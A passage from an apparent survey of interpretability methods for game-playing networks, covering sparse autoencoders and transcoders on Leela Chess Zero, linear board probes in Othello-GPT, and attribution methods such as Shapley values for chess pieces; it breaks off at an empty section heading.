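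Sparse autoencoders don't always improve on the original units, as *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* found for a network with only 32 neurons per square. They help more when a network's units are hard to read. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) applied them to chess and Othello models that read lists of moves, whereas the studies described here concern networks that receive the board.

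### Comparing good and bad continuations

Poupart's *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* is an early attempt on such a network, and studied convolutional versions of Leela Chess Zero. To find features connected with plans and not only with the current position, Poupart sampled a good continuation and a worse one from a starting position. The autoencoder received the activations for the starting position and for a later position from one of the two continuations.

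Poupart divided the features into a common group c and a distinguishing group d, and added the following term to the training objective:

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

Here + and − refer to the good and the worse continuation, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The first part makes the common features take the same values in both continuations. The second discourages any distinguishing feature from being active in both.

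The autoencoder had 2,048 features for 256-dimensional activations. On average, 73 features were active, and the reconstruction explained 81 per cent of the variance. Poupart presents one feature that seems to concern protecting pieces and another that seems to concern threats by a rook.

The separation into distinguishing and common features was weak. A simple classifier used the features to predict whether a position came from a good continuation. Its F-score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.566 with the distinguishing features and 0.537 with the common ones. Random guessing on evenly matched pairs would give about 0.5. Some features were also useless for interpretation. One activated mostly on a1, whatever stood there, and another activated on almost the whole board in one continuation but was inactive in the other example shown. Poupart compares features like the second to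 lookup tables because they memorise a particular line of play.

### From stored values to computations

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer holds, but not how the network computed it. A transcoder addresses the computation. In each layer of a transformer, a small network called an MLP processes each square's list of numbers separately after the attention step. The transcoder receives the same input x as the MLP and learns to reproduce the MLP's output:

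z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero. The equations resemble those of the autoencoder, but the target is now y, the MLP's output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the list z must be much longer than x for the transcoder to separate meanings that the MLP's own units mix together.

Even if a transcoder copies an MLP's output well, the MLP doesn't necessarily work through the same features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out that without a known correct answer, nobody can verify whether such features are genuine or artefacts of the reconstruction. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues, based on language models, that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", and hypothesises that others correspond to small groups of neurons that are active together. If so, part of what a transcoder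 finds was already visible in the MLP's neurons.

### Decomposing Leela Chess Zero

In April 2026, Lin, Jin and colleagues published the most complete decomposition of a chess network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They studied BT4, a Leela transformer with 15 layers that represents each square with 1,024 numbers. BT4 solved 99.6 per cent of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7 per cent of mate-in-five puzzles without search.

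Lin and colleagues trained a transcoder for every MLP. For attention, they used a method called low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. Each of its features has an attention pattern A, where A_ij is the attention that square i pays to square j, and reads one number v_j from each square. Its activation on square i is

z_i = A_i1 · v_1 + A_i2 · v_2 + … + A_i64 · v_64

Each product is the contribution of one source square. For instance, if a feature on h7 has attention 0.8 to d3 and 0.2 to h3, and the numbers on those squares are 5 and 1, its activation is 4.0 + 0.2 = 4.2, nearly all of it from d3. A display can therefore mark both the square where a feature is active and the square the information came from, whereas an NMF heatmap shows only where the feature is active.

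Each layer had 16,384 transcoder features and 16,384 attention features, for a total of 491,520 across the network. On each square, 30 of each kind could be active per layer. The training data was 800 million tokens from human games on the website Lichess, equivalent to 12.5 million complete boards of 64 squares. The analysis used another 100 million tokens.

Three chess players with ratings above 2100, 2000 and 1000 then scored features from 1 to 5 for consistency and complexity. Consistency is how well the squares that activate a feature fit together, and complexity is how complicated the pattern appears.

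| | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Attention features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| MLP neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The players did not see the source squares of the attention features, because these would have revealed which features came from attention. That probably lowered the attention score. There were only three raters, but the wide gap between transcoder features and neurons suggests that in BT4 the transcoders did more than rediscover readable neurons, although some features may still match a neuron. The scores don't measure whether a feature matters, since a detector for one's own pawns would get the top score for consistency.

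### Checking features against the rules of chess

For a selection of readable features, Lin and colleagues wrote rules that a program could check. They counted a feature as active on a square if its activation exceeded 10 per cent of its maximum. Precision is the share of active squares on which the rule holds, and recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule on which the feature is active. These are some of the results, with layers numbered from 0 to 14:

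| Feature | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Square where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square a bishop can reach (attention) | 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Square of the same colour as the player's king (attention) | 7 | 100% | 8.6% |
| Starting square of the network's top move | 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |
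| Destination of the network's top move | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |

The perfect score for knights is unsurprising because the input already marks every knight. The pawn and bishop features are better evidence because the input doesn't mark what a piece can capture or reach, given the other pieces on the board.

The starting-square feature has the strangest combination of figures, with 88.0 per cent precision but only 1.7 per cent recall. In a thousand positions, each with one top move and so one starting square, the feature is active on 17 of the starting squares and about two other squares. A randomly chosen square would be the right one in only 1 of 64 cases, so the feature is clearly related to starting squares. But it misses nearly all of them, so nobody could use it to find out which piece the network would move.

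Lin and colleagues attribute low recall mainly to feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides a general property among several narrower features. One feature might mark the starting squares of rook moves on open files, and another those of retreating knights. Their rule, "starting square of the top move", would then apply to each feature but be too broad. This is plausible, but the precision and recall of one feature can't establish it, because they don't measure which features are active on the other 983 squares. Recall could also be low because the feature's activation often falls just short of the 30 largest, so the transcoder sets it to zero.

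High precision can mislead when a rule is easy to satisfy. Half the squares on the board have the same colour as the king's square, so a feature active on random squares would reach 50 per cent precision. The four squares diagonally next to the king always have that colour too, so a feature that marked only those would score 100 per cent precision but at most 12.5 per cent recall. The figures alone could not have ruled out this narrower description, but Lin and colleagues show an example of a feature that covers all the squares of the same colour as the king's square.

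### Tracing a missed mate in one

Lin and colleagues also used the features to study why BT4 went wrong in one position. White's queen on h3 can give mate by capturing the h7 pawn, supported by a bishop on d3. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent. It preferred a pawn capture on g7, at 35.8 per cent, and gave 26.1 per cent to a queen capture on d7.

To find the features responsible, they used steering, which adds a multiple of one feature's contribution to the network's running values:

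h_new = h + α · a · w

where a is the feature's activation, w is its direction and α sets the size of the change. With α = −1, the contribution disappears. For each candidate move, they removed one feature at a time, kept the 200 with the largest effects on the move's probability, and measured how these features affected one another.

Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop's control from d3 to h7. Cutting this connection in all three lowered the probability of mate from 28.75 to 23.35 per cent. Applying α = −2 to their directions lowered it to 0.7 per cent, but this setting subtracts more than the features contributed and may put the network into a state that no position produces.

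Another attention feature marks squares that an opposing rook defends along its rank. It was active on g7, which Black's rook on f7 defends, and inactive on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied the activation from g7 to h7, as though the rook defended the pawn there, the probability of mate fell to 9.32 per cent. This is a convincing test because it changes a specific piece of information and the direction of the effect is predictable.

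The most surprising result concerns White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate. Without it, BT4 gave the mating move 91.7 per cent. Removing just the feature for "own pawn" on g2, while leaving the pawn on the board, gave almost the same result:

| Move | Original position | Pawn removed | Pawn feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
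| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

Lin and colleagues explain this as "defensive fixation". They argue that the g2 pawn makes the queen on h3 appear protected and White's king appear safe, so the network favours cautious moves. Removing the pawn feature reduced a feature for queen exchanges on h3 by 37 per cent. But suppressing the queen-exchange feature directly, with α = −2, raised the probability of mate by only 3.62 points, compared with 61.8 points for the pawn feature. Copying a feature for rook and queen threats from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points, compared with 34.6 points for the pawn feature.

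The experiment clearly shows that BT4's choice depends on the pawn and that one first-layer feature carries the relevant information. The explanation that BT4 is too cautious has much weaker support, because the features meant to connect the pawn to the move each account for a small part of the change. These features may have larger effects in combination, or the pawn may affect the move mainly through features that the explanation leaves out.

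### Features of competing moves

Beyond this position, Lin and colleagues compared the features behind the network's two most probable moves. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of features in both sets by the number in either set. The overlap averaged 7.05 per cent, compared with 0.17 per cent for randomly chosen features. It fell to 1.63 per cent when the network strongly preferred one move, and rose to 13.7 per cent when both moves started from the same square. BT4 therefore seems to use largely separate sets of features to evaluate competing moves. Splitting could exaggerate this separation, because two moves that depend on the same general property would count as unrelated if the dictionary had a separate, narrower feature for each.

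In later layers, the influential features were increasingly on the move's starting and destination squares. This is partly because the policy head scores each move using only the final values on those two squares. By the last layer, information on any other square can affect the move's probability only by changing the scores of other moves.

### Twenty features from each Chessformer layer

Monroe and colleagues applied a related method to MAIA-3, their Chessformer network for predicting human moves. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature contribute to the output of its own layer and of later ones. They trained theirs on two of the network's eight layers, numbered 3 and 4 counting from 0, in an earlier version of the model. The outputs are

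ŷ_3 = W_(3→3) a_3 + b_(3→3)

ŷ_4 = W_(3→4) a_3 + W_(4→4) a_4 + b_(3→4) + b_(4→4)

where a_3 and a_4 are the activations of the features belonging to each layer. If layer 3 detects a pin and layer 4 merely passes it on, one feature can account for both, whereas two separate transcoders would each need their own. The sparsity penalty uses the tanh function, which levels off at high values, so a strong feature costs little more than a moderately strong one. This reduces the underestimation that a penalty in proportion to the activation causes.

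Monroe and colleagues found that some features were hard to interpret until they looked at the active squares. For example, several boards might seem to have nothing in common until the display shows that the active square is always one from which a knight could give check.

There were 8,192 features, too many to show, so Monroe and colleagues displayed the first 20 from each layer. Because the features' order is arbitrary, this sample is roughly unbiased and includes the failures. Of the 38 features with captions, they labelled six "not interpretable" and a seventh "not fully interpretable". Others have precise descriptions, such as an enemy knight pinned by the player's bishop, or an enemy king in danger of mate on the back rank.

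The captions also show problems that a selection of features would have hidden. One feature in layer 3 responds to "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option", which is the kind of mixed meaning that the method should remove. Features 8 and 16 in the same layer have nearly identical descriptions, both about squares that pawns of both colours control. They may differ in a way the descriptions miss, or they may be one feature that was split in two.

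The sample represents only two layers, which Monroe and colleagues chose partly because early tests suggested they were among the easiest to interpret. The captions also describe only the inputs with the highest activations.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Features can explain only the part of a layer's output that they reproduce. Lin and colleagues report that, for every transcoder and attention module in BT4, the average length of the error is less than 0.3 of the average length of the output, and the explained variance is above 0.6. For a module at both limits, the squared error would be about 9 per cent of the output's squared length but 40 per cent of its variance. This is possible if roughly three quarters of the squared length comes from an offset that is the same for every position. The constant b_D can reproduce such an offset without any features, so explained variance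 is the more informative measure.

Monroe and colleagues report an error of 1.6 per cent on outputs scaled to a standard size, which implies much better reconstruction. They also report a sparsity of 0.90. If this is the share of inactive features, about 800 of the 8,192 are active on a typical square, compared with 30 per module in BT4. The figures are not directly comparable because the networks differ, but they illustrate a general trade-off. More active features reproduce the output more accurately but give the analyst more to interpret for each square.

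An average error also does not show which information is missing. Suppose a pattern appears on only one square in 100,000 but decides the game when it appears. A transcoder could miss it completely with almost no effect on the explained variance.

The missing part did not directly distort the steering experiments on BT4, because Lin and colleagues changed values in the original network rather than replacing its layers with the transcoders. But it could contain steps in the network's calculation that no map of features can show, including some of the steps missing from the explanation of the g2 pawn.

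### How dictionary size changes the features

The training objective itself encourages splitting. Suppose the network uses one direction for "own bishop here" and another, at right angles to it, for "an enemy pawn attacks this square". Both directions have length 1. When both properties are present at strength 1, using two separate features gives a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature for "own bishop attacked by a pawn", pointing midway between the two directions, reproduces the activations equally well at strength √2, with a penalty of only about 1.41. A dictionary with spare features will therefore tend to add this combination, even if the network never treats it as a unit. With a fixed limit of 30 active features, the combination also helps because it uses one of the 30 instead of two.

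The more general features then become harder to recognise. The "own bishop here" feature stays inactive whenever the combined feature activates instead, so its recall falls even though its description is otherwise right. Researchers call this feature absorption, and Lin and colleagues mention it as another possible cause of their low recall.

The number of features is therefore partly the experimenter's choice. With 36 factors, one pattern may cover all diagonal moves, while a set of 16,384 features may include separate ones for bishops attacking pawns on the kingside and bishops retreating to the back rank. Neither list is the network's own set of concepts, so the number of features in a layer does not measure how many concepts the network has learned.

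An analyst can learn more by training several dictionaries of different sizes, from different random starts, and checking which features recur. An analyst can also test for splitting with a single dictionary. For BT4's starting squares, this could mean collecting every last-layer feature that is active mainly on those squares and calculating what share of them the features cover together. If a few dozen features cover 95 per cent, splitting explains the first feature's 1.7 per cent recall. If they cover only 10 per cent, the network must represent most starting squares in some other way, or in the part of the output that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

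## What changes when the network reads a list of moves?

In all the networks examined so far, an activation belonged to a known square, so it could be drawn on the board. Networks such as ALLIE receive only the moves played. A transformer of this kind keeps one list of numbers for each move, and none of those numbers belongs to a particular square. An analyst must find out whether these activations encode the board position before drawing them on a board.

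Most of this research uses Othello. The game starts with four discs in the centre of an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board. The list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but working out the colour of each disc means keeping track of every colour change.

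### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. It has eight layers and keeps 512 numbers for each move. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and nothing in the input indicates which squares are neighbours. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Another learned from four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games, with the rest held back for validation.

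The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. That network's error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02 per cent.

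They then trained probes to predict from one layer's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe uses only weighted sums. Their nonlinear probe computes some weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero and combines the results in a second set of weighted sums. These are the error rates at the best layer for each:

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
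|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, while the nonlinear probe recovered almost the whole board from the network trained on random games. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

However, a nonlinear probe can do some of the computation itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe, rather than the network, computed the board. The poor result on the untrained network makes it unlikely that the probe did all the computation, but it could still have combined simpler facts that only the trained network had worked out.

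Li and colleagues also edited the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then counted how many of the network's predicted moves were wrong for the edited board. The edit made the predictions mostly fit the new board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. For boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

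### Why "mine" and "yours" worked

The explanation began with a single neuron that Nanda describes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. The neuron seemed to respond to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another when it was Black's turn, and to the opposite colours when it was White's. This suggested that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe trained only on positions with Black to move was almost perfectly accurate, and it also worked fairly well on positions with White to move once its two colours were swapped.

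Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested this systematically on the network trained on random games:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A short calculation shows why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let s be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when s and t are equal. A linear probe for "black" has to find numbers w₁, w₂ and b such that

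w₁s + w₂t + b

is positive when s = t = 1 and when s = t = −1, and negative in the other two cases. Adding the two positive cases gives 2b > 0, and adding the two negative cases gives 2b < 0, so no such numbers exist. A nonlinear probe has no difficulty, because ReLU(s + t − 1) + ReLU(−s − t − 1) equals 1 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probe did something like this.

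The 75 per cent accuracy for colour labels is also less impressive than it seems. According to Li and colleagues, always answering "empty" is wrong about 53 per cent of the time, so about 47 per cent of squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would be right about 73 per cent of the time.

AlphaZero's encoder already separates the mover's pieces from the opponent's, so the network doesn't have to learn to do so. Othello-GPT learned a similar convention by itself, probably because a move's legality depends only on which discs belong to the player making it. Nanda and colleagues take their result as a warning against imposing human categories on a network. The failure of the first linear probe showed only that the network didn't store colours linearly.

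The linear probe also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for the more elaborate method. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors per position.

### Later checks on the recovered board

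Several later studies found the same kind of board in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer Othello-GPT. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on single variants of the game and on mixtures of variants, and again recovered "mine", "yours" and "empty" with linear probes. The probes were less accurate in early layers and in networks that had learned more than one game. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained seven kinds of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello moves, and presents its results as more direct evidence that such models can learn the board's layout.

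Much of the board is predictable from where discs were placed, so a probe can be fairly accurate without any knowledge of captures. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses that accuracy as a floor and scores each probe by how much of the distance from the floor to perfect accuracy it covers. The linear probe for colours was 74.5 per cent accurate and scored −30 per cent, which implies a floor of about 80 per cent. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" was 98.6 per cent accurate and scored 92 per cent. This score is stronger evidence than a comparison with an untrained network, because it separates the hard part of the task from the easy part.

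The same study's nonlinear probe for colours reached 89.2 per cent on Li and colleagues' released network, well below the 98.3 per cent they reported. The two figures come from different probes, and Li and colleagues found that probes with more hidden units are more accurate. With colour labels, therefore, accuracy depends on the probe as much as on the network.

### Drawing a neuron through the probe

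The probe's directions also make it possible to draw a neuron's weights on a board, even in a late layer. In Stockfish's first layer, each weight belongs to a known piece on a known square. A neuron in layer 5 of Othello-GPT instead has 512 incoming weights with no individual meaning, but the analyst can compare the whole list w with each direction d:

cos(w, d) = (w · d) / (|w| · |d|)

The result is close to 1 if the neuron's input rises along that direction, close to −1 if it falls, and 0 if the direction has no effect. Nanda used two directions per square: "mine" minus "theirs", and "empty" minus half of "mine" and half of "theirs". Drawing the results gives one board for ownership and one for emptiness.

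For neuron 1393 in layer 5, the boards showed an empty C0, an opponent's disc on D1 and one of the mover's discs on E2 (Nanda numbers the rows from 0). These squares lie on a diagonal, so the pattern makes C0 a legal move. Nanda then took the positions from recorded games with the highest activations, worked out the actual boards from the moves, and found that D1 always held an opponent's disc and E2 always held the mover's.

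A tidy picture like this can still leave out much of what the neuron does. The probe's 124 directions, 64 for ownership and 60 for emptiness (the four central squares are never empty), accounted for 64 per cent of the neuron's input. If the percentage refers to squared length, a random list of 512 weights would score about 124/512, or 24 per cent, so the result is well above chance but leaves 36 per cent unexplained.

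Nanda also compared the neuron's activations across all positions, with and without the pattern. Nearly all the high activations occurred when the pattern was present, but many positions with the pattern had negative activations, so the pattern was necessary but not sufficient for a high activation. The neuron also slightly raised the score for playing on D1, which makes no sense if the neuron activates when D1 is occupied.

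The probe can also mislead. In one drawing, several neurons in layer 4 each seemed to work out whether a particular square was empty. Nanda realised this was odd, because the network can get this information much earlier by checking whether anyone has played there. The probe's "empty" directions overlapped with the directions the network uses to score moves. Only empty squares can be legal moves, so a probe trained on a late layer can use a high move score as evidence that a square is empty. The neurons in the drawing matched the move-scoring directions more closely than they matched the "empty" directions.

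### A bag of heuristics?

In 2024, a group in a research training programme run by Nanda studied how Othello-GPT computes the board and the legal moves. They provisionally concluded that it combines many rules, each covering a small part of the board. One such rule is roughly "if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, treat B4, C4 and D4 as more likely to be theirs". The rule does not depend on who owned B4 and C4 beforehand, so it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct the error.

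The best evidence concerns legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of the kind that neuron 1393 detects, each a line of discs that makes one move legal. The group counted each neuron as "on" when its activation exceeded some threshold, and compared this with the patterns present in 60,000 positions. They found 610 neurons that detected a set of patterns for a single move with an F-score above 0.99. In layers 4 to 6, such neurons covered 75.2 per cent of all patterns. With an F-score threshold of 0.9 and no restriction to one move, neurons covered 90.6 per cent.

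They then switched off pattern neurons in games where the patterns occurred. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5 per cent and hardly affected other moves. In the last layer, it raised the probability by 15 per cent, so those neurons normally make legal moves less probable. The group suggests that these neurons even out the probabilities, since moves in the training games were chosen at random from the legal ones. The small effect in the middle layers may be due to redundancy, because Li and colleagues trained the network with dropout, which randomly disables parts of it during training and so encourages backup mechanisms.

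Other neurons responded mainly to the number of moves played. This is useful because corner moves can't be legal in the first few turns and are more likely to be legal later.

The group acknowledged that the network might also contain a single compact algorithm. One commenter argued that the evidence couldn't distinguish such an algorithm from a collection of local checks. A circuit that adds numbers in parallel also looks like many unrelated local checks, although a short recipe generates it. The argument applies to the legal-move neurons because Othello's one-sentence rule for legal moves generates all 1,036 patterns.

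Another objection was that the network's design allows few alternatives to heuristics. A person would update the board after every move, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers for up to 60 moves. By the time it has worked out an earlier board, it has no layers left to use the result for the current one. It must therefore work with provisional guesses, and a member of the group agreed that a collection of heuristics is a reasonable solution under those limits. Others suspected that the network was too large for the task and could memorise rules that a smaller one would have to generalise.

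The neuron-level findings convincingly describe the last step, from board to moves, but the account of how the network computes the board rests on far fewer worked examples. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) extends the approach by describing neurons with decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions. It checks the trees against probes for the board, for discs that have just changed colour and for the square just played.

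### Using a known board to test autoencoders

Researchers can also use networks that read moves to test sparse autoencoders, because a program can compute the true board and check which parts of it the features capture. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues did this in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, with more than 500 autoencoders for each of two networks. One was Othello-GPT, and the other had the same design but learned from 16 million human chess games in standard notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". The chess network predicts a legal move 99.8 per cent of the time, although "Nf3" doesn't include the square the knight came from.

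Their first measure, coverage, asks whether individual features match individual facts about the board. For chess there are 768 facts, one for each kind of piece on each square. A feature counts as "on" when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction t of its maximum. Coverage is then

Cov = average over facts g of [ max over features i and thresholds t of F₁(i, t; g) ]

where F₁ = 2PR / (P + R), P is precision and R is recall. A score of 1 means that every fact has its own perfect detector.

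The second measure, board reconstruction, allows features to share the work. Using 1,000 games, the program lists for each fact all the features that indicate it with at least 95 per cent precision. In 1,000 other games, it predicts that the fact is true whenever any feature on the list is on, and computes the F₁ score for the whole board. These were the best results:

| Game and measure | Linear probe | Autoencoder, trained network | Autoencoder, untrained network |
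|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Feature splitting can account for the gap between coverage and reconstruction. Suppose four features each detect a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, and none gives a false alarm. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so the best F₁ for coverage is 0.4. Together they detect all of these positions, so reconstruction is perfect.

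The gap between the autoencoders and the probes is more worrying, because it shows that the autoencoders miss information present in the layer. Nobody could have measured that loss directly on language models, where there is no true board to check against. The older measures also failed to separate autoencoders with 4,096 features from those with 8,192, while the larger ones scored better on the new measures.

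Reconstruction scores can overstate how much of the board the features represent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points to a score of 0.52 in layer 1, where probes find little information about the board, when the test includes pieces on their starting squares. A feature that only indicates the first few moves of a game would predict a rook on a1 with high precision without representing the rook. Leaving out pieces that have not moved, or subtracting the score of a guess based on the move number, corrects for this.

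Both measures also depend on a list of facts that researchers wrote. Low coverage can mean the autoencoder failed or that the network doesn't represent those facts in that form. Karvonen and colleagues found that features usually describe pieces as "mine" rather than as White's, so they used only positions with White to move. If they had mixed both sides' turns and kept the colour labels, good features would have scored badly for the same reason as the first linear probes.

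### What a recovered board proves

An accurate linear probe shows that a layer contains the board in a form that later layers can easily read. But the 99.6 per cent accuracy that Nanda and colleagues report is an average over squares. If errors were independent, the probe would get all 64 squares right on only about 77 per cent of boards (0.996^64 ≈ 0.77). Errors probably cluster in difficult positions, which would mean more perfect boards but more errors on each of the others. An analyst should therefore draw the recovered board next to the true one before interpreting a neuron in a particular position.

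The probe also doesn't show that the network always works out its moves from its board representation. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probe read every square correctly with the earliest at which the network's legal-move predictions were correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. It still happened when they checked only the squares that determine which moves are legal. Yet editing the board representation in these later positions still changed the predictions correctly, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. The network may have a shortcut for nearly full boards and use the board representation alongside it.

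A network that uses its internal board to predict moves does not necessarily use it for other tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) fine-tuned networks that play legal Othello on small sets of randomly generated answers, then examined how they extended those answers to other games. A network that relied on the board should tend to treat two lists of moves alike if they lead to the same position. The study found that the networks did not use the board in this way. This result is compatible with the editing experiments, which tested only the task the network had been trained on, but it rules out the stronger claim that Othello-GPT applies a general-purpose model of the game to any question about a position.

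## Which pieces on the board led to the chosen move?

Attribution methods score how much each piece in a given position contributed to one of the network's outputs, such as the probability of the chosen move or the predicted result. Each score comes from comparing the position with another input in which the piece is fainter, absent or unknown, so it is only as reliable as the network's response to that other input.

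### Gradients, removals and Shapley values

The simplest gradient method computes ∂f/∂x_i, the slope of the output f with respect to each input entry x_i. Multiplying the slope by the entry itself, a method known as input times gradient, leaves scores only for pieces on the board, because all the other piece entries are 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline x′, often all zeros, to the real input x:

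φ_i = (x_i − x′_i) · average over α from 0 to 1 of ∂f/∂x_i at x′ + α(x − x′)

These scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). With a zero baseline, however, every input on the path between x′ and x contains fractional pieces. At α = 0.3, for example, each piece is present at 30 per cent strength.

Perturbation methods avoid fractions by changing the input in whole steps. The most common one, occlusion, removes one piece and measures how far the output falls. Shapley values come from the theory of how cooperating players should share a joint profit, and they extend occlusion to many partly filled boards. For n pieces,

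φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of the other pieces. One can get the same number by placing the pieces on the board in a random order, noting how much the output rises when piece i arrives, and averaging over all orders.

A made-up network shows how far the methods can disagree. Let x be 1 if a certain bishop is on the board, let y be 1 if a certain pawn is, and let

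f = x + 6x(1 − x)y

On any real board x is 0 or 1, so the second term vanishes and only the bishop matters. With both pieces present, the scores are:

| Method | Bishop | Pawn |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | −5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 0 |

Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the pawn because the pawn raises the output whenever the bishop's input value is between 0 and 1. Occlusion and Shapley values are correct in this case because they only use boards where each piece is either present or absent.

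They can still mislead when pieces do the same job. Suppose the output is 0.8 if a condition on two rooks holds and 0.5 if it doesn't, and both rooks are present:

| Condition | Fall when one rook goes | Shapley value of each rook |
|---|---|---|
| At least one rook is present | 0 | 0.15 |
| Both rooks are present | 0.3 | 0.15 |

In the first row, occlusion suggests that neither rook matters, and Shapley values correct this. But Shapley values are the same in both rows, so they can't show whether one rook can substitute for the other or both are needed. An analyst can tell the two cases apart by computing both scores.

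### What does it mean to remove a piece?

Zeroing a piece's entry in AlphaZero's encoding empties its square, and the network processes the result as a real position in which one side has less material. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, point out that removing or adding a single piece is likely to change the nature of a chess position drastically, which makes it hard to isolate what that piece contributed.

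If the encoding has a separate entry for "empty", emptying a square differs from setting all its entries to zero. In a Connect Four network with planes for red discs, blue discs and empty cells, clearing a red disc's entry without setting the "empty" entry describes a disc of unknown colour. A normally trained network has never received such an input, so its response may be arbitrary.

A more careful approach is to average over what could plausibly stand on the square, given the rest of the board. Suppose a black knight stands on f6 and the chosen move has a probability of 0.5. Judging by the other squares, f6 would hold a knight with 60 per cent probability, nothing with 30 per cent and a bishop with 10 per cent. If the chosen move has a probability of 0.2 with f6 empty and 0.4 with a bishop there, the average is

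0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.40

The knight's score is then 0.10, compared with 0.30 when the square is emptied. Averaging therefore gives a low score to a predictable piece. It also needs a model of what the square could plausibly contain, and that model can be wrong.

Every chess position must include both kings, so Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, keeps them fixed. The paper shows a position from a tournament game in which the best move is a king move, but the method cannot give the king credit. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, a thesis, avoids this problem by moving pieces as well as removing them. It adapts LIME, a method that fits a simple weighted sum to a model's outputs for many altered inputs. On 102 chess puzzles, the adapted version performed about as well as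 the best existing techniques. Its score for a king presumably depends on where the king is moved, because the king may be safe on one neighbouring square and in check on another.

Removing a pinned piece causes a subtler problem. Suppose White has a king on e1 and a knight on e4, Black has a rook on e8, and the e-file is otherwise empty. On White's turn, removing the knight puts White in check and makes most moves elsewhere on the board illegal. The probability of each of those moves drops to zero, so the knight appears decisive for them, although it only shields the king. On Black's turn, removing the knight gives an illegal position, because White can't be in check when Black is to move.

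Spinnato repairs illegal positions by giving the turn to the other side, and assigns an even score of 0.5 if that fails. In the example, the repaired position is legal, but it is now White's turn instead of Black's, so the measured difference includes the value of having the move as well as the value of the knight.

### Explaining the move and not the evaluation

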